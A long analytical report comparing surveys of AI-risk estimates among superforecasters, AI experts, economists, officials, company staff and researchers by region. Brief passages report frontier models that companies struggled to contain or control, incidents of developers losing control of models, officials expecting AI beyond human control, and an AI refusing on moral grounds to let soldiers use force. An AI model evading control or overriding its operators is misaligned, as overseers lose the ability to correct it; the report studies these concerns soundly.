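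The failure to converge is weaker evidence of deep disagreement than it looks, because the conditions for debate were poor. Participants wrote in comment threads, and one later recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. He had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another participant said he had kept wanting to set up calls to understand the assumptions behind people's numbers.

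The participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's answers, gave low estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people. The institute cautions that nobody knows whether this skill carries over to forecasts about 2100. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

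Another possible explanation is that the method rewarded typical opinions as much as good judgement. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that those most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other participants' forecasts. When most participants give low estimates, someone who also gives a low estimate and assumes that others agree will score well without any special insight.

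After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, which suggests that the two groups did not disagree mainly about whether such AI would be built.

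However, even the rise may be partly due to a change in the question. The earlier question was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up was worded only as "the probability of human extinction", without specifying a cause. In the main tournament, the median estimates for extinction from any cause were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds. Participants may have repeated those earlier estimates in the follow-up.

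Despite the eightfold gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent existential disasters. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on such risks. They apparently considered AI less dangerous than nuclear war but more neglected.

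### Checking the short-term forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The best and worst participant groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between a median performer and one at the 57th percentile.

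On AI alone, the specialists' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters', though both groups expected slower progress. The institute looked at three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Across all four outcomes, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the specialists.

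On climate technology, the specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters, the reverse of the result for AI. Both groups expected cheaper hydrogen from renewable electricity, and faster growth in machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, than actually occurred. The specialists forecast that hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Because the specialists expected faster change in both fields but were more accurate only on AI, better general judgement can't explain the pattern.

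The four AI results all reflect one surprise, the speed at which language models improved, so they should not count as four separate successes for the specialists. They still weaken the superforecasters' position somewhat, because one argument for a low risk was that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time to do much harm this century.

The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk, so the accuracy results don't help readers decide whose risk estimates to trust. Most of the 38 questions used to measure accuracy covered two or three years, and individual participants did no better on them than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. If some participants had done much better than that rule, readers would have had a reason to defer to their risk estimates.

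A larger batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his writing on superintelligence, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%.

### A panel drawn from four fields

The XPT had too few economists and policy researchers to compare professions. LEAP, which the institute started in June 2025, has 339 experts, of whom 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists and about four in five of the economists are professors. The policy group includes staff of the Brookings Institution, RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the AI Now Institute. The organisers chose prominent people whom policymakers would probably consult, so the panel represents the leading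 people in each field better than its ordinary members.

In the first three waves, panellists forecast such things as the share of working hours in which people will use AI, spending on AI, and AI's scores on hard mathematics problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports no systematic differences between the four fields. The institute compared each of the six pairs of fields on 68 forecasts and found 32 statistically significant differences in 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20, and since the same people appear in many of the comparisons, 32 is not much more than that.

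The result surprised people who expect economists to doubt rapid progress and company staff to be enthusiastic about it, but it has limits. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers August and September 2025, 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers took part. With about 60 people in a field, a comparison between fields will often miss a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation. The first waves also asked about capabilities and adoption, not mass death, so an economist and a computer scientist who agree on how much electricity AI will use in 2030 could still disagree about whether it will cause mass death.

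The panel shows more clearly how much experts in the same field differ. When forecasters could express uncertainty, about 49% of the variation in answers came from doubt within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between forecasters. Asked whether AI will solve or help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. Knowing a panellist's profession would have helped very little in predicting which quarter they were in.

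The panel's superforecasters agreed with its experts more than the XPT results would suggest. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of forecasts about the speed of AI progress. Where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected slower progress. For example, they expected driverless cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the experts expected 20%.

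### Economists on capabilities and growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* examines similar questions in more depth and separates beliefs about the technology from beliefs about its consequences. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They paid experts $100 an hour for a questionnaire that took eight hours on average. About 3% of the 4,866 experts they approached completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting the sample changed the results little.

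Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios, in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, with 45.0% for slow and 12.6% for rapid. As in LEAP, respondents were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so these are not quite their own probabilities for the scenarios.

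Estimates differ much more within groups than between them. The team combined company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts" for most of its analyses. The middle half of this group gave the slow scenario between 16.5% and 60%, a range of more than 43 points, whereas the economists' and superforecasters' averages for that scenario differ by about six points.

The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth in the US economy.

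| Group | 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even if AI advances rapidly, the groups nearly agree on economic growth for the rest of this decade. By the late 2040s, however, the AI experts expect growth of 5.3% in that case and the economists 3.5%, rates at which an economy doubles in about 13 and 20 years respectively. The economists are cautious about how much very capable machines would speed up growth, citing slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and the experience of earlier general-purpose technologies.

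Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario and a growth forecast under it, so Karger and colleagues could separate two sources of disagreement. Two economists might both expect 4% growth under rapid progress but disagree about how likely rapid progress is, or they might agree on its likelihood but expect 3% and 8% growth. Karger and colleagues found that the second kind of disagreement accounts for most of the spread in long-run forecasts, and that differences between groups were small relative to disagreement within them, even with the gap in the table.

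These forecasts don't measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Respondents gave a middle forecast and, for some questions, a low and a high one, with a 10% chance that the outcome would fall below the low forecast and a 10% chance that it would exceed the high one. An economist who saw a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 could give the same three numbers as one who saw no such risk, because a 5% chance fits within the 10% beyond either forecast.

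### Catastrophe in slow and rapid worlds

LEAP asked directly about catastrophe in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It used the XPT's threshold for catastrophe but asked for separate forecasts assuming slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Assuming slow progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the median forecasts for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%.

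The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The XPT superforecasters' median estimates in 2022 were 2.13% for AI and 9.05% for all causes, which implies a share of roughly a quarter.

The risk in the moderate scenario should fall between the slow and rapid figures, at 2% to 10%. Applying the economists' weights of 38.6% (slow), 47.4% (moderate) and 14.0% (rapid) gives a 3% to 7% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. This estimate is only rough because it combines medians from two groups of people.

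The economists' 14% for rapid progress may already be too low. In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier.

Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than experts do, but they gave a higher one for a smaller disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently accept that AI is likely to cause harm, but doubt that a deadly accident would escalate until it killed hundreds of millions of people.

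The threshold of 10% of humanity also leaves out political disasters. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democratic economies, which include the United States, India and Germany, will have become authoritarian by 2040. The catastrophe figures would not reflect the concern of someone who fears that outcome most.

### People who work on existential risk

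People who have made a career of preventing such disasters give the highest median estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

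Everyone in this group answered 5% or higher, so the lowest answer was at least as high as the median among AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

The organisers invited people for their role in work on existential risk, and people who think the danger negligible rarely make a career of it. The organisers acknowledged that the survey's sample was self-selected and probably leaned towards concern. One critic also objected that they had partly selected people who already shared a particular outlook, then circulated memos promoting some of its conclusions. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The objection to the guest list is harder to dismiss, and even within AI safety the survey missed or underrepresented some groups, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development.

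The question's wording also raised the figure, because it included disempowerment and named no cause, so nuclear war and engineered pandemics counted too. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another said that most of his estimate came from nuclear war and the collapse of civilisation. An XPT forecaster with the same views would have reported a much smaller number for extinction caused by AI.

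When people in this group expect powerful AI to arrive explains little of the variation in their risk estimates. The median attendee gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People who named earlier dates tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variation.

### Where the large gap lies

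The table compares these groups with the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts. Its rows cover three different outcomes, so only severalfold differences deserve much attention.

| Group | Answers collected | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | June–October 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
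| AI Impacts researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies) by 2100 | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, if progress is slow or rapid | 2% or 10% |

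The large gap is between superforecasters and summit attendees, not between academic disciplines. Experts from LEAP's four fields gave much the same forecasts of AI progress, and economists differ from AI experts mainly on economic growth if machines become very capable. This evidence is indirect because it concerns technology and growth, not catastrophe. Still, a gap that wide between disciplines would have to come entirely from beliefs about disasters, among people who otherwise expect much the same future.

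People who work on existential risk give the highest estimates and superforecasters the lowest, with ordinary AI researchers and the LEAP experts in between. In 2022 the XPT's AI experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12%, which is higher than the LEAP experts' figure even for rapid progress. Many of the XPT's experts came from the effective altruism movement, so a broader group of AI specialists would probably have been closer to the LEAP median.

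Grouping people by profession can hide this division, because several of the groups include safety specialists. LEAP's policy researchers include staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the dangers of advanced systems, and of the AI Now Institute, which focuses on corporate power and existing harms. If staff of the two organizations gave very different answers, the median for policy researchers could still resemble the median for economists.

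Superforecasters are skilled at short-term prediction, but their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 are no more uniform. Among the 88 in the XPT, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

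## Universities, AI companies and government compared

If a salary from an AI company leads people to play down the dangers, company researchers should give lower probabilities of catastrophe than university researchers. Three teams have published answers that allow some comparison by employer: AI Impacts, the UCL team and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Only AI Impacts asked for a probability. LEAP's industry and policy groups made similar forecasts to its academics, but the forecasts were about technical progress, not disaster.

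### Company and university researchers

Researchers in industry seem slightly more hopeful about AI than academics and about as fearful. On AI Impacts' direct question about extinction or disempowerment, both groups gave a median of 5%. On the question with five outcomes, Grace and colleagues report that industry researchers gave a median of 12.75% to an extremely good future and 30% to a good one, while academics gave 10% and 25%. Both groups gave 15% to a bad future and 5% to an extremely bad one.

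The finding about fear is the less secure of the two, because both medians could be 5% even if 45% of academics and only 30% of company researchers had answered 10% or more. Company researchers were also much less likely to answer the survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared sectors in the UCL survey because they expected institutions and their incentives to shape what researchers worry about. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But similar shares in every sector thought that most people don't understand those risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. So company researchers are more likely to think that the public's lack of understanding leads to too much worry.

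Researchers in firms and elsewhere also differed a little when asked an open question about their greatest worry. In firms, 7% named hype, compared with 4% elsewhere, and 9% named jobs, compared with 7%. The environment was named by 2% of university researchers but hardly anyone in a firm. If about a fifth of the 3,718 respondents worked in firms, a gap as large as the one on hype would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, and one as large as the gap on jobs about one time in 20.

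Researchers' concerns differ more with what they expect of AI than with where they work. Among those who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 2% named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 10% of those who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues mention no difference between sectors on existential risk, but they could have missed a moderate one. If the sectors were equally worried, only about 25 of the 126 people who named existential risk would have worked in firms.

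Company and university experts differ most on trust. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, including ones on business, policy and ethics. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Even if only 100 of the experts had worked at companies, chance would produce a gap at least half that size only about one time in 25.

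| Question | Answers collected | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or disempowerment (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | 12.75% | 10% |
| Hype is the greatest worry (UCL) | June–July 2024 | 7% | 4% |
| Jobs are the greatest worry (UCL) | June–July 2024 | 9% | 7% |
| Firms should train AI only on works whose creators gave explicit permission (UCL) | June–July 2024 | 43% | 47% |
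| Little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly (Pew) | August–October 2024 | 39% | 60% |

Some of the 21-point gap in trust between university and company experts may come from the share of women in each group. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If women also trusted companies less than men did by the same 27 points, and made up 40% of the university experts and 20% of the company experts, that would explain about five points of the gap. An expert can distrust companies because of how they handle personal data and still think extinction very unlikely, so the gap in trust is weak evidence of different beliefs about catastrophe.

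The MIT Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues included too few company staff to compare them with other groups. It recruited 102 people from universities, 12 from government and nine from frontier AI companies. For some risks only 34 people gave ratings, so perhaps one came from a frontier company. Pew also had too few government experts to report their answers separately, and O'Donovan and colleagues grouped government with industry when describing their sample.

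### What officials answer

Few surveys ask government officials how likely an AI catastrophe is. The most direct is an American survey of 111 current and former national security practitioners, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues report the results in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute.

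The survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) defined a catastrophe as an event in which AI causes at least 10 million deaths. Forty percent of respondents thought there was at least a 5% chance of one by 2050, so the median answer was below 5%.

The XPT's AI experts were more worried than the officials. In 2022, their median estimate was a 5% chance of a far larger catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2050. Any event on that scale would also kill at least 10 million people, so if the officials had been as worried, at least half of them would have answered 5% or more. The share was 40%, and a gap of 10 points is only just larger than chance would explain in a group of 111, so the two groups may not be far apart.

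The institute also asked officials to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe and to state the highest risk they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. For 61% of them, the estimated risk was at or above the highest they would accept. The institute modeled these questions on a decision the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to judge the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and whether those odds were low enough to proceed.

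This design measures separately how large respondents think the risk is and how much risk they would accept, which most surveys combine. If both questions concerned the same catastrophe, at least 21% of respondents put the risk below 5% but still at or above their limit. Officials can therefore be alarmed by a probability that an AI researcher would consider ordinary. However, the 61% whose estimate was at or above their limit include people whose estimate equalled it, and they may be content for AI development to continue.

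A third of the respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the lead author said that respondents were "very confident" of this, which can be true of at most a minority of them. Some who expect a loss of control may not expect mass death, since the foreword to the report notes that experts disagree about what form a loss of control would take.

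The officials worried most about misuse, and 72% of them ranked adversaries' use of AI, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats. Twenty-five specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were asked separate questions, and 70% of them expected AI to meaningfully raise the risk of bioweapon development within three years.

The respondents were probably more interested in AI than officials in general, because 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of *AI and the Future of National Security*, 47% had experience in the Defense Department and 36% in the State Department. The funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, although the think tank says it chose the sample size to avoid a bias in either direction. Tkeshelashvili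 adds that recent security incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models happened after the survey closed and would probably have changed the answers.

Polls of legislators and their staff have mostly asked about AI topics other than catastrophic risk. Between 3 and 31 May 2023, YouGov polled a representative sample of 108 British members of parliament, about a sixth of the House of Commons. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI, while 23% felt they understood what it means for citizens and society. The topics included jobs, fairness, the speed of development, and uses such as disinformation and online safety, but not catastrophe. In the United States, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the aides polled wanted a combination of federal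 and state rules, which they could want for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

*What Washington Says About AGI* scores the public statements of members of Congress and finds that roughly 20 of the 535 seem to take artificial general intelligence very seriously. They don't all fear it. Senator Bernie Sanders talks about its dangers, while Representative Rick Crawford does not discuss existential risk. The other 500 or so may be unconcerned, or may have worries they haven't stated publicly.

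Every member at a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026 voiced anxieties about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Min's office, describes the mood as existential. But its opening examples are pornographic images of real people, federal workers who give chatbots sensitive data, and AI that refuses on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force, so the reporter may be using "existential" to mean a general unease.

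The campaign group ControlAI briefs British members of parliament and asks them to sign its statement on the dangers of AI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 members from three parties, that would require the government to report on possible causes of AI emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Signatures collected after these briefings show that the argument can persuade some politicians, but not what the rest think.

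### What company staff say

Nobody appears to have published a representative poll of staff at the leading AI companies on catastrophic risk. AI Impacts' industry respondents had published at academic venues, and may work for a carmaker or a bank rather than a leading AI company. The public learns about beliefs inside OpenAI or Anthropic from journalists, open letters and people who resign.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.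 OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Doubting that a model is safe to release is different from expecting a catastrophe. An employee may fear that criminals will use the model for cyberattacks that cost billions, yet think extinction very unlikely. Conversely, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, but the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that he considers current models low-risk. His estimate therefore depends mainly on what he expects of future systems.

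Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 drew attention to disagreement inside the companies. The same newsletter reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

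Public statements by employees cannot show what percentage of them share a view, because nobody knows how many agree but have kept quiet. For example, 1,171 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 call for an international framework. If 20,000 employees could have signed, the signatories would be 6% of them. Support would also be 6% if every supporter signed, but 29% if only one in five did and 59% if one in ten did. Someone may agree and not sign because they fear for their job or dislike open letters.

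A list of signatures gives, at best, a minimum number of supporters. A news report that "many" employees hold a view doesn't give even a minimum, because reporters hear mostly from people who want to talk. A single estimate such as Hubinger's also doesn't show what is typical at Anthropic.

Timing also makes these statements hard to compare with the surveys. The surveys that found the same median in industry and academia date from 2023, while the employees Axios describes spoke three years later, about far more capable systems. University researchers may have become more worried over the same period.

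### Who gains from a high or a low estimate

O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism when people assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. A company researcher may own shares that would lose value if governments imposed strict rules, which gives them a motive to play down the danger. Survey answers partly fit this concern. Company staff have more trust in companies and more often think that the public worries too much, but in AI Impacts' anonymous survey they did not give lower probabilities of extinction.

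Company experts may trust AI companies more than university experts do because they have a financial interest in them, because people who distrust the companies seldom apply to work there, or because insiders know of precautions that outsiders don't see. Pew also found that university and company experts have similar confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, so company experts are not simply more trusting of large institutions. This finding fits all three explanations equally well.

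The figures on hype are harder to explain by self-interest. Companies profit from inflated claims about what AI can do, yet company researchers complained about hype more often than academics did, perhaps because they see how the marketing differs from the product. However, the category also includes complaints about exaggerated fear, so it would count a company researcher who thinks the dangers are overblown. In one answer that O'Donovan and colleagues quote, the respondent objects both to overhyping AI and to seeing it "as an evil in and of itself".

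A financial interest can also affect what a company does without affecting what its staff believe. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the cost alone, while society at large benefits. An engineer may think the risk is 10% and keep building because she expects competitors to build the same system anyway. A company's decision to continue is poor evidence that its employees consider the risk small.

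Others suspect the opposite, that companies exaggerate the danger. A product that could end civilisation sounds powerful, which may attract investors, and strict licensing could burden small competitors more than large ones. Safety teams, institutes and campaigners also depend on the belief that there is a danger to prevent. If these interests had strongly inflated the answers of company staff, the staff's median answer in 2023 should have been higher than the academics', but it was not.

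The medians could be equal because two biases cancel out. AI Impacts thinks people in industry are probably more likely than academics to recognise its name, which might draw in those who already worry about AI. If financial interest also lowered industry respondents' answers, their median could stay at 5%. There is no sign that this happened, but it cannot be ruled out from the published figures.

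A commercial motive does not easily explain the alarm in the statements of 2026. A company earns little from a model that its own staff consider unfit for release, and employees who resign usually give up a high salary. Resigning with a public warning can bring attention and perhaps a post at a safety organisation, so it does not prove sincerity, but it is better evidence of sincerity than an executive's warning about a product he still sells.

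Employees may also be more worried because they have seen stronger models than the public has. If the models that Axios describes are as hard to control as staff say, outsiders will underestimate the danger until stronger models are released, which would explain why alarm rises first inside the companies. A fair test would compare employees who work with their company's strongest models to colleagues who don't, but nobody has published such a comparison. Access does not seem to be the whole explanation, since Hubinger's risk estimate is high for the coming decade but low for current models.

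Government officials depend on companies for much of what they know about AI. In the national security survey, one respondent complained that policymakers rely on industry voices and have "no independent capacity for evaluation". Officials' estimates are partly second-hand, so their agreement with companies is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had each tested the systems.

Finally, hiring and resignations can change a company's average opinion without anyone changing their mind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and a company with that reputation attracts people who already worry about catastrophe. Resignations by worried staff have the reverse effect. If 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers think a catastrophe likely and 100 of those 300 resign, the share falls from 30% to 22%. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety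 Report*, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many follow his advice, the remaining staff will appear less worried in later polls, and the universities and institutes that hire the others will seem to have become more worried.

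## What researchers and students in China, the United States and elsewhere answer

In the October 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median chance of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The medians for those educated in North America and in Europe were both 5%. These results suggest roughly the opposite of the common claim that Chinese AI experts worry less about catastrophe than their Western colleagues.

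### Researchers by place of first degree

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for high-level machine intelligence by the region where respondents had studied. Of these respondents, 624 had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. Those who had studied in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than the rest for a 50% chance of such machines. If the overall date of 2047 is roughly an average of the two groups, weighted by size, the Asia group's date was around 2040 and the rest's around 2051.

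In 2016 and 2022, too, researchers educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those educated in North America. AI Impacts' two answer formats can't explain the 11-year gap, even though answers in the two formats differed by 17 years, because AI Impacts assigned the formats at random and each region received about the same mixture.

The next table shows median answers from October 2023. The first five columns of figures come from the question with five long-run outcomes, and the last column comes from the direct question about extinction or disempowerment.

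| First degree in | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Other places | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% | 5% (Europe) |

Graduates from Asia were more hopeful than the others on the question with five outcomes. Their medians came to 45% for good outcomes and 15% for bad ones, compared with 35% and 20% for North American graduates. Both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, but on the direct question the Asian graduates' median was twice that of the North Americans.

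Part of the explanation may be that the question with five outcomes tells respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, and the direct question doesn't. Researchers who doubt that it will ever exist should give a lower answer to the direct question, and those from Asia may have fewer doubts. This could explain why the Asian median on the direct question was above the North American one, but not why it was above the 5% that researchers from Asia gave for an extremely bad outcome. To give those answers, they would also have to fear catastrophes from weaker AI, or regard some forms of disempowerment as less than extremely bad.

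A simpler explanation is that answers cluster at 5% and 10%. Across the three wordings of the direct question, about 46% of all respondents answered 10% or more. The median for graduates from Asia was 10%, so at least half of them answered 10% or more. If they made up 39% of the sample, as they did for the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, then at most 44% of the others answered 10% or more. The gap between the two groups could be as small as six percentage points, 50% against 44%, though it may be larger. A doubled median therefore does not mean that researchers from Asia are twice as worried.

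AI Impacts uses the regional figures to defend its survey against one kind of bias. If people worried about AI had been more likely to answer because they recognised the organisers' names, the effect should have been strongest among researchers educated in the United States, where those names are presumably best known. But the North American median was no higher than the European one and lower than the Asian one. The argument is reasonable, although it depends on a guess about where people know AI Impacts.

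AI Impacts announced its 2024 wave without regional figures, so the comparison still depends on answers from October 2023.

### A degree from Asia and a job in China

The published figures do not separate China from the rest of Asia, so we can't infer a Chinese median from the Asian one. Suppose that half of the 624 graduates from Asia had studied in China, and that 42% of them gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, compared with 60% of the other half. The share for Asia would be 51%, which is enough for a median of 10%. But the median for those educated in China would be 5%, and their share of 42% would be slightly below the 44% calculated for the rest of the world.

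The Asian group also includes people who have since moved abroad. Their colleagues, the news they read and the rules they work under may now be American or European, and they may have held different opinions from those who stayed before they left.

Even so, AI Impacts' choice to sort researchers by where they took their first degree suits a study of upbringing and education. If researchers' views form early, sorting them by their employer's country would mix those views with the effects of migration. The choice is less suited to a study of national AI policy, because a government that wants to know what its own researchers think needs to know where they work.

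### Three hundred researchers in China

The UCL survey did ask respondents which country they worked in, and 3,765 people in 92 countries answered. The table converts O'Donovan and colleagues' percentages into approximate numbers of people and adds an estimate for India. They report that 714 respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of them in China or India. Subtracting those in China leaves about 130 in India.

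| Country or region of work | Share of those who named one | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 29% | 1,090 |
| United States | 25% | 940 |
| United Kingdom | 11% | 410 |
| China | 8% | 300 |
| India | 3% | 130 |

A sample of 300 people is large enough to measure common opinions but too small to measure rare ones. If half of all researchers in China agreed with a statement, a random sample of that size would usually come within six percentage points of the true share. Across the whole survey, 3.4% of those who named their greatest worry wrote about existential risk. At that rate, about nine people in China would have done so. If the rate in China were 5%, the expected number would be 13, but chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in eight even if the expected number were nine. For India, the expected number is four, which is too few for any comparison.

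O'Donovan and colleagues used five variables in their statistical tests of the free-text answers: gender, sector, optimism, whether respondents thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, and what they thought of the public's understanding. Country was not one of the five, but they did check whether researchers in Britain differed from the rest on any major issue, so that they could compare their results with polls of the British public. They found no substantial differences. This is some evidence that answers vary little among countries with similar universities and a shared language of public debate. It does not extend to China, where researchers work under a different government and mostly read different news.

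The 300 are also an unusual part of China's AI workforce. People who publish in English and answer an English questionnaire probably have more contact with foreign colleagues than engineers who write in Chinese for domestic companies. It is hard to guess whether that contact makes them more or less worried, because they may have seen more of both the Western arguments about extinction and the Western objections to them.

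Language affects what people answer as well as who is chosen to answer. People tend to write less in a second language, and the UCL team sorted short answers by their wording. A respondent may write "misuse" and leave out the specific danger they had in mind, such as a terrorist designing a virus. This could make answers more general among researchers in China, and also among those in France or Brazil.

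### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Researchers who survey people inside China have more often sampled students and the general public. In *Survey*, an article in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, Corvino and Li (2024) report answers that 1,028 students in Beijing gave between 18 and 20 April 2024. About half attended Tsinghua University and half Peking University. These are the two most prestigious universities in China, both have large AI programmes, and many of their graduates go on to influential posts.

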